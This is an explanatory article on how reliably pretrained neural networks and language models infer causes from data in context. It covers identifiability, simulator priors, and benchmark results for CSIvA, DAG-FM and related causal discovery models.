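# How reliable is in-context causal inference by AI models used in science?

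## What it means to infer causes in context

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, such as whether a drug prevents a disease or whether a policy lowered unemployment. It requires more than prediction. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks built for causal inference, gives the example of storks and birth rates. European regions with more storks also have higher birth rates, so a model can predict births rather well from stork counts, but it would be a poor guide to whether adding storks would increase births.

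To answer a causal question, an analyst usually studies the dataset, proposes an account of what causes what, picks an estimator (a formula or algorithm that turns data into a number) to suit that account, then tunes and fits it. The analyst repeats this work for each new dataset. In the last few years, researchers have built neural networks that take a whole dataset as input and return a causal answer in a single pass, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context causal inference. The term "in-context" comes from language models, which can pick up a new task from the text in their prompt. Scientists can also ask a language model a causal question by pasting in a table or just describing the variables.

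Whether to believe the answer depends on what the model learned from and on whether the data could have settled the question.

### Causal models, confounders and colliders

A structural causal model is a set of equations that each define one variable in terms of its direct causes and random noise. In the tutorial's small example, X is pure noise, T = X² + 1 + noise, and Y = T − X + noise. To simulate a row of data, a program draws the noise and computes X, then T, then Y. The causal graph shows the model as a diagram, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Here the arrows run from X to T, from X to Y and from T to Y.

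An intervention, written do(T = t), replaces the equation for T with the constant t and leaves the other equations unchanged. Selecting the rows in which T happened to be large is different, because X tends to be far from zero in those rows, whereas X keeps its usual spread after an intervention. Researchers can intervene in an experiment, but with observational data they can only select rows.

X in this model is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes a 1986 comparison of open surgery for kidney stones with a less aggressive procedure called PCNL. Surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones, against 86.7% for PCNL, and 73.0% of large stones, against 68.8%. When both sizes are pooled, PCNL has the higher rate, 82.6% against 78.0% for surgery, because doctors had been sending the small stones, which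 were easier to clear, to PCNL.

The remedy is to compare success rates within each stone size and then weight the two sizes by their share of all 700 patients, 51% small and 49% large. The weighted rates are 83.3% for surgery and 77.9% for PCNL. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone one way and treating everyone the other way. If stone size was the only confounder, this effect was about 5 percentage points in favour of surgery, whereas the raw figures favoured PCNL by nearly 5 points.

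Adjusting for every variable in the table can add bias, because some of them may be colliders. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it, or selecting on it, creates a new association between its causes. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020, in which only front-line health workers and people ill enough for hospital got a test. Among those tested, the health workers included many mild cases, and everyone else was severely ill. Working in health care would then look protective, even if it made the disease worse. Analysts therefore need to distinguish colliders from confounders, where adjustment removes bias, but Griffith and colleagues warn that the prior knowledge needed to do this can be hard to come by.

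### Recovering a graph and estimating an effect

Causal inference covers two tasks. In causal discovery, the goal is to recover the causal graph from a table of variables. In effect estimation, one column of the table is already marked as the treatment and another as the outcome, and the goal is to estimate how much the treatment changes the outcome. CSIvA, an early network for in-context causal inference, returns a graph, while Do-PFN and CausalPFN return effects.

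Effect estimation usually relies on three assumptions: the measured variables account for all confounding, every sort of person had some chance of receiving each treatment, and one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, with only one version of each treatment. Under these assumptions, the weighting used for the kidney stones recovers the effect of an intervention from observational data alone. The result depends most on the assumption about confounding, which Stith and colleagues call untestable in practice.

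Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. If a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind will not determine it.

### Two models, one distribution

The simplest failure of identifiability needs only two variables. Let X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.36. Then Y has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. In the reversed model, Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + noise, with the same noise distribution. X then has variance 1, and the covariance is again 0.8. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models produce the same distribution of data.

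The two models differ under intervention. Setting X = 1 gives Y a mean of 0.8 in the first model but leaves it at 0 in the second, where X has no influence on Y. A hidden common cause can also produce the same data, for example if an unmeasured Z has variance 1 and X and Y each equal 0.894Z plus separate noise of variance 0.2.

| Model | Variances of X and Y | Covariance | Mean of Y under do(X = 1) | Mean of X under do(Y = 1) |
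|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hidden Z causes both | 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The graphs in the first two rows are Markov equivalent. Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences, meaning statements that one variable carries no further information about another once the values of certain others are given. The graphs X → Y and Y → X both imply no such statement, so they are equivalent. (The third row brings in a variable nobody measured, which takes it outside the definition, though the data cannot tell it apart either.)

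Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a graphical test for whether two causal graphs are equivalent. As Ni (2026) states it in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, two graphs are equivalent if arrows join the same pairs of variables and the graphs share the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Ni's example has three variables in a chain, X → Y → W. Reversing both arrows gives an equivalent graph, and so does making Y the common cause of X and W, yet X affects W only in the original. Making Y a collider gives a graph that is not equivalent, because X and W become independent, which data can show. Observational data can therefore determine the direction of some arrows but not others.

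Further assumptions can make the causal direction identifiable. If the relation is linear and the noise is not Gaussian, a line fitted in the causal direction leaves errors that are independent of the cause, while a line fitted in the reverse direction leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictor but not independent of it. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved that Gaussian data are enough to identify the direction when every noise term has the same variance. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because its noise variances are 1 and 0.36. Ni also points out that changing the units of one variable changes its noise variance, and so can break the condition, without changing the causal graph. An experiment could test whether X causes Y without any of these assumptions, by setting X to 1 in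 enough cases and checking whether Y changes.

### Training on simulated causes

The networks built for these tasks learn by amortized inference, which means that most of the computation happens once, during training, and the trained network can then analyze each new dataset with little computation. The developer first writes a simulator that generates random causal models, and the distribution of those models is the prior. Training then repeats one cycle up to millions of times.

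1. The program draws a causal model from the prior, with a random graph, random equations and random noise distributions.
2. It simulates an observational dataset from that model.
3. It computes the true answer from the same model. For discovery this is the graph. For an effect, the program replaces the treatment's equation with a constant and runs the model again.
4. It passes the dataset, without the answer, to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can take an entire table as input. The transformer outputs a probability for each possible answer.
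5. It scores the output by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A probability of 0.5 on the truth costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this recipe for ordinary prediction, where the hidden answer is the label of one row, and named the result a prior-data fitted network (PFN). Training for ordinary prediction can also use real tables, but causal training mostly cannot, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. Real observational data therefore lack the answers that step 3 needs.

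The reason the recipe works takes a few lines of algebra. Write D for a dataset, τ for the true answer and q(τ | D) for the network's output. Write p(τ | D) for the posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to the possible answers once D is in hand, starting from the prior. Now collect all the simulations that happened to produce the same D. Their true answers can differ, since different causal models can produce the same data, and the proportions in which the answers occur are exactly p(τ | D). The network receives only D, so its output is the same for all of them. Its average loss over the collection splits in two:

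average of −log q = average of −log p + average of log(p / q)

The first term is the entropy of the posterior, which measures how uncertain the answer remains given D. It does not depend on the weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Averaging over all simulated datasets gives

expected loss = constant + average over D of KL(p(· | D) ‖ q(· | D))

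So the loss can fall only if the network's output gets closer to the posterior on average, and the program never has to compute the posterior. Müller and colleagues proved this for prediction, and Stith and colleagues report matching proofs for the causal quantities that Do-PFN and CausalPFN estimate. Müller and colleagues also tested their network on Gaussian processes, a family of models whose exact posterior has a formula, and its means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

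In the two-variable example, suppose the simulator produces only the first two models in the table, each half the time. Every dataset is equally likely under both, so the posterior for "X causes Y" is always 50%. A network that outputs 50% has a loss of 0.69, which is the constant that further training cannot reduce. A network that outputs 90% has an average loss of 1.20, and the extra 0.51 is the divergence. The best available estimate of Y's mean under do(X = 1) is 0.4, which neither model gives.

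If the simulator instead produces the first model nine times out of ten, the ideal network assigns that model a probability of 90% on the same data and achieves the lowest possible loss. This confidence comes entirely from the developer's choice of simulator.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee holds only on average over simulated datasets. A kind of dataset that appears once in a million simulations contributes a millionth of its divergence to the loss, so the network can be badly wrong on it while barely increasing the loss. The theorem does not cover datasets the simulator cannot produce, and its derivation includes no check of whether the prior matches the real world.

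Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured the first of these problems on a prediction task. They chose a prior for which Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow but trustworthy sampling method, could approximate the posterior, and found a small gap between its results and a PFN's. The network deviated from MCMC on small datasets when the training sizes were spread evenly, and on large datasets when the training sizes were weighted towards the small end. Some error persisted in rare settings even in bigger networks, and networks that differed only in their random seed and training draws gave different results. Averaging several networks helped. These findings are fairly reassuring for data that resemble the simulations.

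A dataset can fall outside the training simulations because of its size alone. TabPFN, a PFN for tables, trained on at most 1,023 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on longer tables. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) saw no reason to think that such a network still behaves like a Bayesian posterior on datasets larger than those it was trained on, so he looked for another explanation for the improvement. He found that the transformer design reduces random variation in the output as rows are added but does not reduce bias, so predictions from a large dataset can be very stable and still inaccurate.

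Older Bayesian software can also start from a wrong model, but Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) explain in *BayesFlow 2* why the problem is worse for amortized inference. An MCMC sampler that has converged returns the correct posterior for the assumed model, however poor that model is. When real data contain structure that the simulations lacked (simulator mismatch), an amortized network can fail to return even that posterior, and its output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. Their software can check whether a real dataset looks typical of the simulated ones. This check is worth running, but it examines only the observed data. All three models in the table above would pass it equally well, so it cannot show whether the prior favours the right causal direction.

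The choice of prior is a scientific judgement. Do-PFN's prior includes causal models that observational data cannot distinguish, while CausalPFN's includes only models in which the measured variables account for all confounding. Stith and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no one had yet published research on the quality of priors for causal networks. This gap is a concern because the results depend heavily on the prior.

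### Why scientists want these tools

In-context causal inference is attractive because it is fast and does not require researchers to choose and tune an estimator for every dataset. A laboratory with hundreds of small datasets could run a causal analysis on each, and people with no training in the estimators could run these analyses too.

In their tutorial, Stith and colleagues measured the speed and accuracy of three pretrained networks on RealCause-Lalonde, a benchmark that keeps the participants' characteristics from data on a job-training programme and simulates the outcomes, so that the true effects are known. CausalPFN took a median of 18 seconds on an ordinary processor. The T-learner, a conventional method that fits one outcome model to the treated and another to the untreated, took 1,803 seconds. Most of that hundredfold difference arose because Stith and colleagues gave the tuning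 software 900 seconds for each of the T-learner's two models. Less tuning time would have narrowed the gap, with an unknown loss of accuracy.

CausalPFN and the T-learner were close in accuracy. CausalPFN's error on individual effects was slightly lower than the T-learner's on one of the two study populations and slightly higher on the other. Its estimates of the average treatment effect were off by 17% and 24%, compared with 28% and 4% for the T-learner. Do-PFN and the third network, CausalFM, were off by about 90% on both populations because they shrank the effect almost to zero. All three networks ran in the same way on the same data, so ease of use is little evidence that a particular model's answer is accurate. The benchmark is also built to have no hidden confounders, which suits CausalPFN's prior, and Cresswell worked on both CausalPFN and the tutorial.

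An analyst who uses such a network no longer has to write down assumptions about what causes what. Those assumptions are in the simulator's code, written by someone else who had not seen the data.

### Where language models differ

Language models, by contrast, get their basic training by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and their ability to solve new tasks from the prompt came from that training. Their weights also stay fixed while they answer.

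Unlike the PFNs described above, a language model can use the names of variables. The PFNs receive only columns of numbers, so changing the labels "altitude" and "temperature" to "X" and "Y" has no effect on them. A language model's training text contains many statements about altitude and temperature. Given the Gaussian example with those labels, it can correctly answer that altitude affects temperature, even though the data fit both directions equally well. The names carry real information, which a human analyst would also use. But the model may answer without using the dataset at all, and the names may mislead it or be no help where the literature is wrong or lacks relevant information, as is often the case at the edge of research.

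The other difference is that nobody chose a prior over causal models for a language model. A PFN's developer can publish the simulator that defines the prior, and a critic can object that it produces too few hidden confounders. A language model has no equivalent to inspect. Its text training also minimizes log loss, but this pulls its output towards the distribution of text that people write. That distribution may be a sensible guide to causes that people have already understood and described. It doesn't guarantee, even on average, that the output will match the posterior for a new dataset, so the case for trusting a language model's causal answers has to come from testing them.

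## CSIvA: deciding which of two variables is the cause

The smallest problem in causal discovery is deciding which of two variables causes the other. Statisticians know a good deal about when observational data can answer that question, so it is a useful test of whether a trained network can exceed the theoretical limits.

In 2015, the existing methods for deciding which of two variables is the cause each relied on a specialized assumption about the equations or the noise, which an analyst often could not check. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015) proposed training a classifier on thousands of pairs whose causal direction was known, so that it would learn from the data which patterns indicate the direction. They expected this to "greatly reduce the need of explicitly crafting identifiability conditions a-priori". On a collection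 of 82 real pairs, their classifier reached an accuracy of 81.6%, higher than the two established methods they tested alongside it.

That collection was too small to train on, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues simulated their training pairs. In every simulated pair, the effect was a random smooth function of the cause plus Gaussian noise, which is a fairly specific assumption about how effects arise. They tuned the simulator until its pairs resembled the real ones they were about to test. They also noted that when the relation is linear and the noise is Gaussian, both directions are equally likely given the data, and they left that problem for future work.

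### From a table to a graph

*Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) introduced CSIvA, a transformer that maps a dataset to a causal graph. It turns each cell of the table into a vector that records the cell's value and column. Its layers alternately compare the variables within each row and the rows within each column, and they end with one summary per variable. A second transformer then outputs the probability of an arrow for each ordered pair of variables in turn, taking its earlier answers into account.

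Ke and colleagues gave the network both observational and interventional rows, and marked which variable each intervention had set. With unlimited data, interventions on single variables identify the graph without any restriction on the equations. The network's errors fell almost steadily as the share of interventional data rose from 0 to 100%. They also described CSIvA as robust to differences between training and test data, but in their controlled tests of this they changed only the number of arrows in the graphs and one parameter of the probability tables.

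In *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) removed the interventions and used only observational data. Networks of this kind often return the right graph from simulated observational data, even though both causal directions fit such data unless the analyst makes further assumptions. Montagna and colleagues wanted to know where the extra information came from.

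Montagna and colleagues used datasets of 1,500 rows and two variables, one of which caused the other, with no hidden common cause. They trained a network on 15,000 such datasets, then had it predict the causal direction in 1,500 new ones. Each wrong answer counted as an error of 1 and each right answer as 0, so random guessing would average 0.5. They trained each network three times, with different starting weights and fresh simulations, and averaged the results. They also standardized the variables, because differences in variance can reveal the causal direction in simulated data.

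### Three classes in which the data reveal the direction

The training data came from three classes of causal model that theorists had already shown to be identifiable. In these models, N is noise that is independent of the cause X.

| Class | Equation for the effect | How Montagna and colleagues simulated it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear non-Gaussian | Y = aX + N, with X and N not Gaussian | a between 0.5 and 3, positive or negative |
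| Nonlinear additive noise | Y = f(X) + N, with f a curve | f is a small random neural network |
| Post-nonlinear | Y = h(f(X) + N), with h nonlinear and invertible | h cubes its input |

An example from the linear class is Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Y is spread over an interval of width 2 for every value of X, but the spread of X depends on Y. When Y is 0, X can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whereas when Y is close to 2, X must be close to 1. So no equation that adds independent noise to a function of Y could have produced these data. If X and N were Gaussian, neither variable's spread would depend on the value of the other, so the spread would not show which variable is the cause.

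A nonlinear relationship can also indicate which variable is the cause, even when the noise is Gaussian. Suppose Y = X² + N and X is symmetric around zero. Large values of Y come from two separate groups of X values, one positive and one negative, while values of Y near zero come from a single group in the middle, so the scatter of X again depends on Y. In the post-nonlinear class, a further function distorts the sum, but it is invertible, so an analyst can in principle undo it and return to additive noise. A few special combinations of curve and noise still fit both causal directions.

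All of these arguments compare a model with its reversal inside the same class, so they don't rule out a reversed model from a different class.

### Where the networks succeeded and failed

When the training and test data came from the same class with the same noise, most of the networks made almost no errors. They did about as well as DirectLiNGAM and NoGAM, conventional algorithms designed for linear and for nonlinear additive data. (The conventional algorithm for post-nonlinear data did no better than chance on these simulations, so it offers no comparison.)

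Montagna and colleagues then kept the noise distribution fixed and changed the equations from linear to nonlinear. The network had been nearly perfect on linear data, but its error rose to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The nonlinear data still contained enough information for an algorithm with the right assumption to identify the cause.

When the noise distribution changed but the type of equation stayed the same, some networks worked on some new distributions and failed on others, and Montagna and colleagues found it hard to predict which. This may be the more awkward finding for scientists, because they seldom know the shape of the noise in real data beforehand.

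They also tested linear Gaussian data, where both directions fit equally well. They trained several networks on different mixtures of linear and nonlinear models with Gaussian noise, and every network scored about 0.5 on the linear Gaussian test. Checks on validation data showed that the training had worked. Another network, trained only on linear Gaussian data, also scored about 0.5 on all the identifiable classes. None of its training examples contained a statistical sign of the causal direction, so it could not learn to recognize one.

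### One distribution, two trained answers

The most informative experiment uses two models, adapted from earlier theoretical work, that produce the same distribution of data. In the forward model, X and the noise N each follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed and has density exp(−x − e^(−x)), and Y = −X + N. Because this model is linear with non-Gaussian noise, no linear model in which Y causes X fits the data.

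A reversed nonlinear model does fit. Let Y follow the logistic distribution, which is symmetric and bell-shaped, and let X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + M, where M is independent of Y and has density exp(−2m − e^(−m)). To compare the two models, multiply the densities in each. The forward model gives

exp(−x − e^(−x)) × exp(−(x + y) − e^(−(x + y))) = exp(−2x − y − e^(−x)(1 + e^(−y)))

In the reversed model, the logistic density is e^(−y) / (1 + e^(−y))². The density of M, evaluated at x − log(1 + e^(−y)), is (1 + e^(−y))² × exp(−2x − e^(−x)(1 + e^(−y))). Multiplying the two densities cancels the squared terms and leaves the same expression as for the forward model.

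So no amount of observational data can distinguish the two models, but they predict different effects from interventions. Setting X to 2 gives Y a mean of about −1.42 in the forward model and leaves the mean at 0 in the reversed one.

A network trained only on data from the forward model, or only on data from the reversed model, gave the right causal direction for new data from the same model. When the training data were an equal mixture of the two, the error went back to about 0.5.

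Because the distributions are identical, the two successful networks received the same kind of table but gave opposite answers. One identified the Gumbel variable as the cause, and the other identified the logistic variable. If their test sets had been swapped, each network's error rate would have roughly equaled its original accuracy, and no check on the data could have revealed the errors. The networks differed only in their training sets, so the assumption that determined the causal direction must have come from the training data.

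An analyst who runs DirectLiNGAM on these data makes the same kind of choice by assuming a linear relation, but can at least find that assumption in the algorithm's documentation.

As in the earlier Gaussian example, the best possible output for the equal mixture is a probability of 50% for each direction. But at test time CSIvA turns each probability into a yes or a no, so a user who looks only at the finished graph sees an arrow and can't tell that the evidence favored neither direction.

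On this evidence, the hope of 2015 was mistaken, at least for CSIvA, because whoever writes the simulator still has to choose the identifiability conditions.

### Training on several classes at once

Training on more classes may help a network that fails on classes it has not seen, but it is worth trying only if combining classes rarely creates ambiguity. The Gumbel example shows that two classes can be ambiguous together even when each is identifiable alone.

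In 2008, Patrik Hoyer and colleagues proved that additive-noise models rarely fit equally well in both directions. For a given function and noise distribution, a reversed additive-noise model can fit as well only if the distribution of the cause satisfies a certain differential equation. The admissible solutions form a family with at most two dimensions, whereas the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many. For a straight line with Gaussian noise, the equation requires the third derivative of the cause's log density to be zero. Only a Gaussian meets that condition, and its mean and variance are the two dimensions. If the cause were not Gaussian, the direction would be identifiable even with Gaussian noise.

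Montagna and colleagues extend this to the post-additive-noise class, which covers all three rows of the table above. Suppose that a forward model Y = h(f(X) + N) and a reversed model X = k(g(Y) + M) both fit, with h and k invertible. Let B = f(X) + N and A = g(Y) + M be the sums inside h and k. Since X = k(A) and Y = h(B), we have B = f(k(A)) + N and A = g(h(B)) + M. A and B would then fit an additive-noise model in both directions, and by Hoyer's theorem such pairs are rare.

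The exceptions are rare among all possible distributions, but data close to them may be common in practice. Sums of many small influences tend towards a Gaussian, so many real relations may be nearly linear and nearly Gaussian. With 1,500 rows, a nearly ambiguous pair can be as hard to settle as an ambiguous one. The theorem also doesn't cover noise that grows with the cause, or hidden common causes.

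Mixed training worked fairly well within the class. Montagna and colleagues divided the same 15,000 training datasets among two or three types of equation. The error on linear and on nonlinear test data fell to about 0.2, from about 0.5 for a network trained only on one other type, and it fell further on post-nonlinear data. In a separate experiment, they mixed six noise distributions and kept the type of equation fixed. The error then dropped below 0.1 for every noise distribution except one generated with a random neural network, where it was about 0.2 on linear and nonlinear data.

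An error of 0.2 still means that the network gets the causal direction wrong in one case out of five, on simulations that suit it. Part of this error came from splitting a fixed training budget among several types of equation. When there were 15,000 training datasets for each type, the network trained on all of them did about as well as networks trained on a single type, and users no longer had to guess which single-type network to trust.

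Training on a mix of equations and noise broadens the network's assumptions about the data but doesn't remove them. A developer can list a few types of equation, but not every possible noise distribution. Conventional algorithms such as NoGAM, by contrast, work with any noise distribution but only a few types of equation. On linear and nonlinear additive data, algorithms whose assumptions held outperformed the network, though its performance was more even across the classes.

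Montagna and colleagues also tested the networks on real data, using 102 pairs from the collection that Lopez-Paz and colleagues had used and 14 pairs from three smaller datasets. The mixed network matched or beat the single-type networks and four conventional algorithms on each source. They advise caution about this result. The smaller datasets also contain only nine, three and two pairs, so nearly all the evidence comes from the 102.

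### How far the result carries

The experiments cover one architecture, two variables and observational data. Montagna and colleagues argue that other networks should behave similarly, because with unlimited data most of them approximate the same posterior. This is convincing for the Gumbel and linear Gaussian tests, since no architecture can extract information that the data lack. It is less convincing for the failures on unseen types of equation, because the data did contain the answer and another design or longer training might have transferred better.

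They also expect the result to hold for larger graphs, because an additive-noise graph is identifiable if each cause-effect pair in it is identifiable when the effect's other causes are held fixed. But larger graphs can contain colliders, which reveal the direction of some arrows even in linear Gaussian data, so a network can beat chance on such graphs without any assumption about the shape of the equations. Later models for many variables train on much broader mixtures, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *TabCausal* that their model cannot guarantee a unique graph for arbitrary observational data.

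The most important limitation in practice is probably that the simulations had no hidden common causes, so whenever two variables were dependent, one caused the other.

### What data from several environments can add

A scientist can look for more varied data instead of assuming more about the equations. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies datasets from several environments, such as regions or periods, in which the causal equations stay the same while the noise distributions shift. One motivating example is a well-known comparison of employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which did not.

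The Gaussian pair from the previous section shows why this helps. In that pair, Y = 0.8X + noise, where X has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.36. The slopes of Y on X and of X on Y are both 0.8. If X has variance 4 and the noise has variance 0.64 in a second region, the covariance and the variance of Y both become 3.2. The slope of Y on X is still 0.8, but the slope of X on Y rises to 1. If the equation for the effect is the same in both regions, and nothing unmeasured affects both variables, X must be the cause.

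In this example, one extra environment is enough when the relationships are straight lines. Montagna and Locatello prove that two extra environments are enough for arbitrary invertible equations, however many variables the graph has. An earlier result, *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025), also needed two but relied mainly on Gaussian noise.

The proof uses the gradient of the log density, which measures how quickly the log density changes as each variable changes. Subtracting one environment's gradient from another's cancels a term that depends only on the equations. For a variable with no effects, such as Y, the difference is a function of Y's noise multiplied by a factor from the equations. That factor is the same for both extra environments, so dividing one difference by the other removes it. The resulting ratio depends only on Y's noise and is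 therefore independent of X. The ratio for X involves both noises, so it depends on Y. A test of independence can therefore identify a variable with no effects. The analyst then removes that variable and repeats the procedure on the rest.

Montagna and Locatello turned this into an algorithm called MCD and ran it on simulated graphs of 3 to 20 variables, with Gaussian noise, linear and nonlinear equations, and 3,000 rows from each of three environments. They measured the share of true arrows that pointed against the estimated causal order. This share was about 0.1 for 3 variables and 0.3 for 20. Four methods that use a single observational dataset did no better than a random order. Using five or seven environments did not clearly improve the results.

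They present MCD more as a check on the theory than as a tool, and they have tested it only on synthetic data. The theorem also requires that there be no hidden common causes and that the noise of every variable shift between environments. The second condition becomes harder to believe as the graph grows. Unlike CSIvA, MCD is not a pretrained network. A network like CSIvA could take several environments as input, but its simulator would have to keep the equations fixed across environments, and the user would need reason to believe that the real equations stayed fixed too.

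## Graph-predicting models on data unlike their simulations

Two variables allow only three causal graphs, counting the one with no arrow. Five variables allow 29,281 and ten allow more than 10^18, so predicting a whole graph is much harder than choosing the direction of one arrow, even with the help of colliders. *DAG-FM* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pretrained network for tables with many columns and tested it on four kinds of data left out of its training.

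### How DAG-FM builds a graph

DAG-FM works backwards from effects to causes. It consists of two transformers and repeats three steps until no variables remain.

1. The first transformer gives each variable a probability of being a leaf, which is a variable with no effects among those still in the table. DAG-FM picks the most probable one.
2. The second transformer gives each other variable a probability of being a direct cause of that leaf. DAG-FM draws an arrow from every variable whose probability exceeds 0.5.
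3. DAG-FM removes the leaf's column and starts again with the smaller table.

For a chain X → Y → W, a correct run picks W, draws an arrow to it from Y, removes W, and then does the same for Y. The output can never contain a loop. It is a single graph, so, as with CSIvA, the arrows don't show where the evidence was weak.

The training equations come in five kinds. Three are the linear, additive-noise and post-nonlinear classes from the previous section. In the fourth, the causes also control the size of the noise, so Y = g(X) + h(X)N. The fifth, which Chen and colleagues call general, feeds the causes and the noise into one random function, Y = g(X, N). The leaf predictor has a separate output unit, or expert, for each kind of equation and a router that chooses among them. A sixth expert handles variables without causes and anything unfamiliar.

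Each training dataset had 1,024 rows and between 2 and 100 variables, with no hidden common causes. The simulator drew graphs from three families of random graph and noise from ten distributions, and it could use a different kind of equation for each variable in a graph. It standardized each variable as it generated it, and it distorted or rounded some of the finished columns.

Chen and colleagues prove that unlimited data determine the whole graph if every equation comes from the first four kinds and there are no hidden common causes. Their theorem also needs further conditions, which exclude coincidences like the Gumbel pair. It doesn't cover the general equations or the rounded columns, though DAG-FM's training data contain both.

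On 100 new datasets from the prior it was trained on, each with 20 variables and 1,000 rows, DAG-FM found 66% of the true arrows (its recall), and 71% of the arrows it predicted were correct (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.67. FoundCause, the best of four other pretrained networks, scored 0.57, though its developers designed it for data with hidden common causes, which these tests don't include.

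The comparison with older algorithms probably contains a scoring error. On linear data, DirectLiNGAM put only 2% of the true arrows in the wrong order, compared with 9% for DAG-FM. Yet the same benchmark gives DirectLiNGAM an F1 of 0.01 for its arrows, meaning almost none were correct. An algorithm that gets the order almost perfectly right is very unlikely to get almost every arrow wrong, so the scoring code most likely read DirectLiNGAM's arrows backwards.

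### Four tests outside the prior

| What changed | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Three families of random graph | Stochastic block models, in which variables form communities |
| Equations | Five kinds | Noise that depends on the causes, with the whole sum then distorted: Y = h(f(X) + g(X)N) |
| Noise | Ten distributions | Half-normal and Weibull |
| Mixture | The five kinds together | The new kind of equation mixed with the others |

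DAG-FM ranked first among the pretrained networks in all four tests. Chen and colleagues state this ranking in the text but show the scores only in a chart. The ranking alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because DAG-FM could have dropped from 0.67 to 0.58 and still come first if FoundCause had stayed at 0.57.

The shifts are also smaller than they sound. Chen and colleagues set both parameters of the Weibull distribution to 1, and a shape parameter of 1 makes it an exponential distribution, which was one of the ten in training. Half of the noise test was therefore not new. The new equation combines two from training, and the simulator already produced something very close to it whenever it distorted a column whose noise depended on its causes. By the stated settings, that should happen to about one variable in twenty. The mixture test differs even less from training, because many of its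 equations were already used there. The block-model graphs are new, but within a community they look much like the ordinary random graphs used in training.

In a more informative experiment by Chen and colleagues, DAG-FM's accuracy fell noticeably when general equations made up more than half of a dataset, although the model had trained on such equations. Nobody has proved that data from these equations determine the graph. Familiar data can evidently be harder than unfamiliar data if they contain less information about causal direction.

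DAG-FM reached an F1 of 0.62 on real measurements from a laboratory light tunnel and 0.42 on real measurements of proteins in human cells. CAM, an algorithm from 2014, also scored 0.42 on the protein data.

### Other designs from 2025 and 2026

| Model | How it finds the graph | What it returns | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-FM | Removes one leaf at a time | One graph | Assumed absent |
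| DCD-PFN | Finds each variable's neighbourhood, then joins them up | An equivalence class, with some lines undirected | Assumed absent |
| TabPFN-CFM | Scores all pairs at once | Probabilities for arrows, ancestors and hidden causes, plus outcomes | Simulated |
| CDFM | Scores all pairs at once | Arrows and hidden causes, after a cutoff | Simulated in 15% of training batches |
| PFN hybrid | Searches for the graph with the best score | A graph, reliable up to its equivalence class | Assumed absent |

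In *DCD-PFN*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find a variable's Markov boundary, the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest uninformative about it. The boundary contains the variable's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Suppose X and Y are independent causes of Z. Y belongs to X's boundary only because of Z, so when the procedure hides Z and runs the network again, Y drops out. This identifies Z as a collider and fixes the direction of two arrows, from X to Z and from Y to Z. The method leaves other lines undirected unless the rules of graph theory settle their direction.

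The test data differed from DCD-PFN's training data in three ways at once. The training graphs were ordinary random graphs, while the test graphs had a few highly connected hubs. The test data also used explicit functions, such as cubes and exponentials, and had much more noise. DCD-PFN had the best F1 of all the methods, between 0.39 and 0.44. Of the arrows it predicted, 83% to 95% were right, but it found only 26% to 30% of the true ones. On graphs with ten variables and nine arrows, it made 6.6 errors on average, compared with nine for an empty graph.

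It is unclear how much of this failure the shift caused. Guan and colleagues scaled each signal to a variance of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation between 1 and 5. At a standard deviation of 3, a variable's causes explain a tenth of its variance, so perhaps no method could find most of the arrows in 800 rows.

Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, tested TabPFN-CFM on data that differed from its training simulations only in the shape of the functions. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a true arrow gets a higher score than an absent one, so guessing scores 0.5. TabPFN-CFM scored 0.89 for arrows and 0.83 for hidden common causes. AVICI, an earlier network, scored 0.62 for arrows. The two models were much closer in plain accuracy, at 91% and 89%, because most pairs of variables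 have no arrow and a model that predicts none is usually right.

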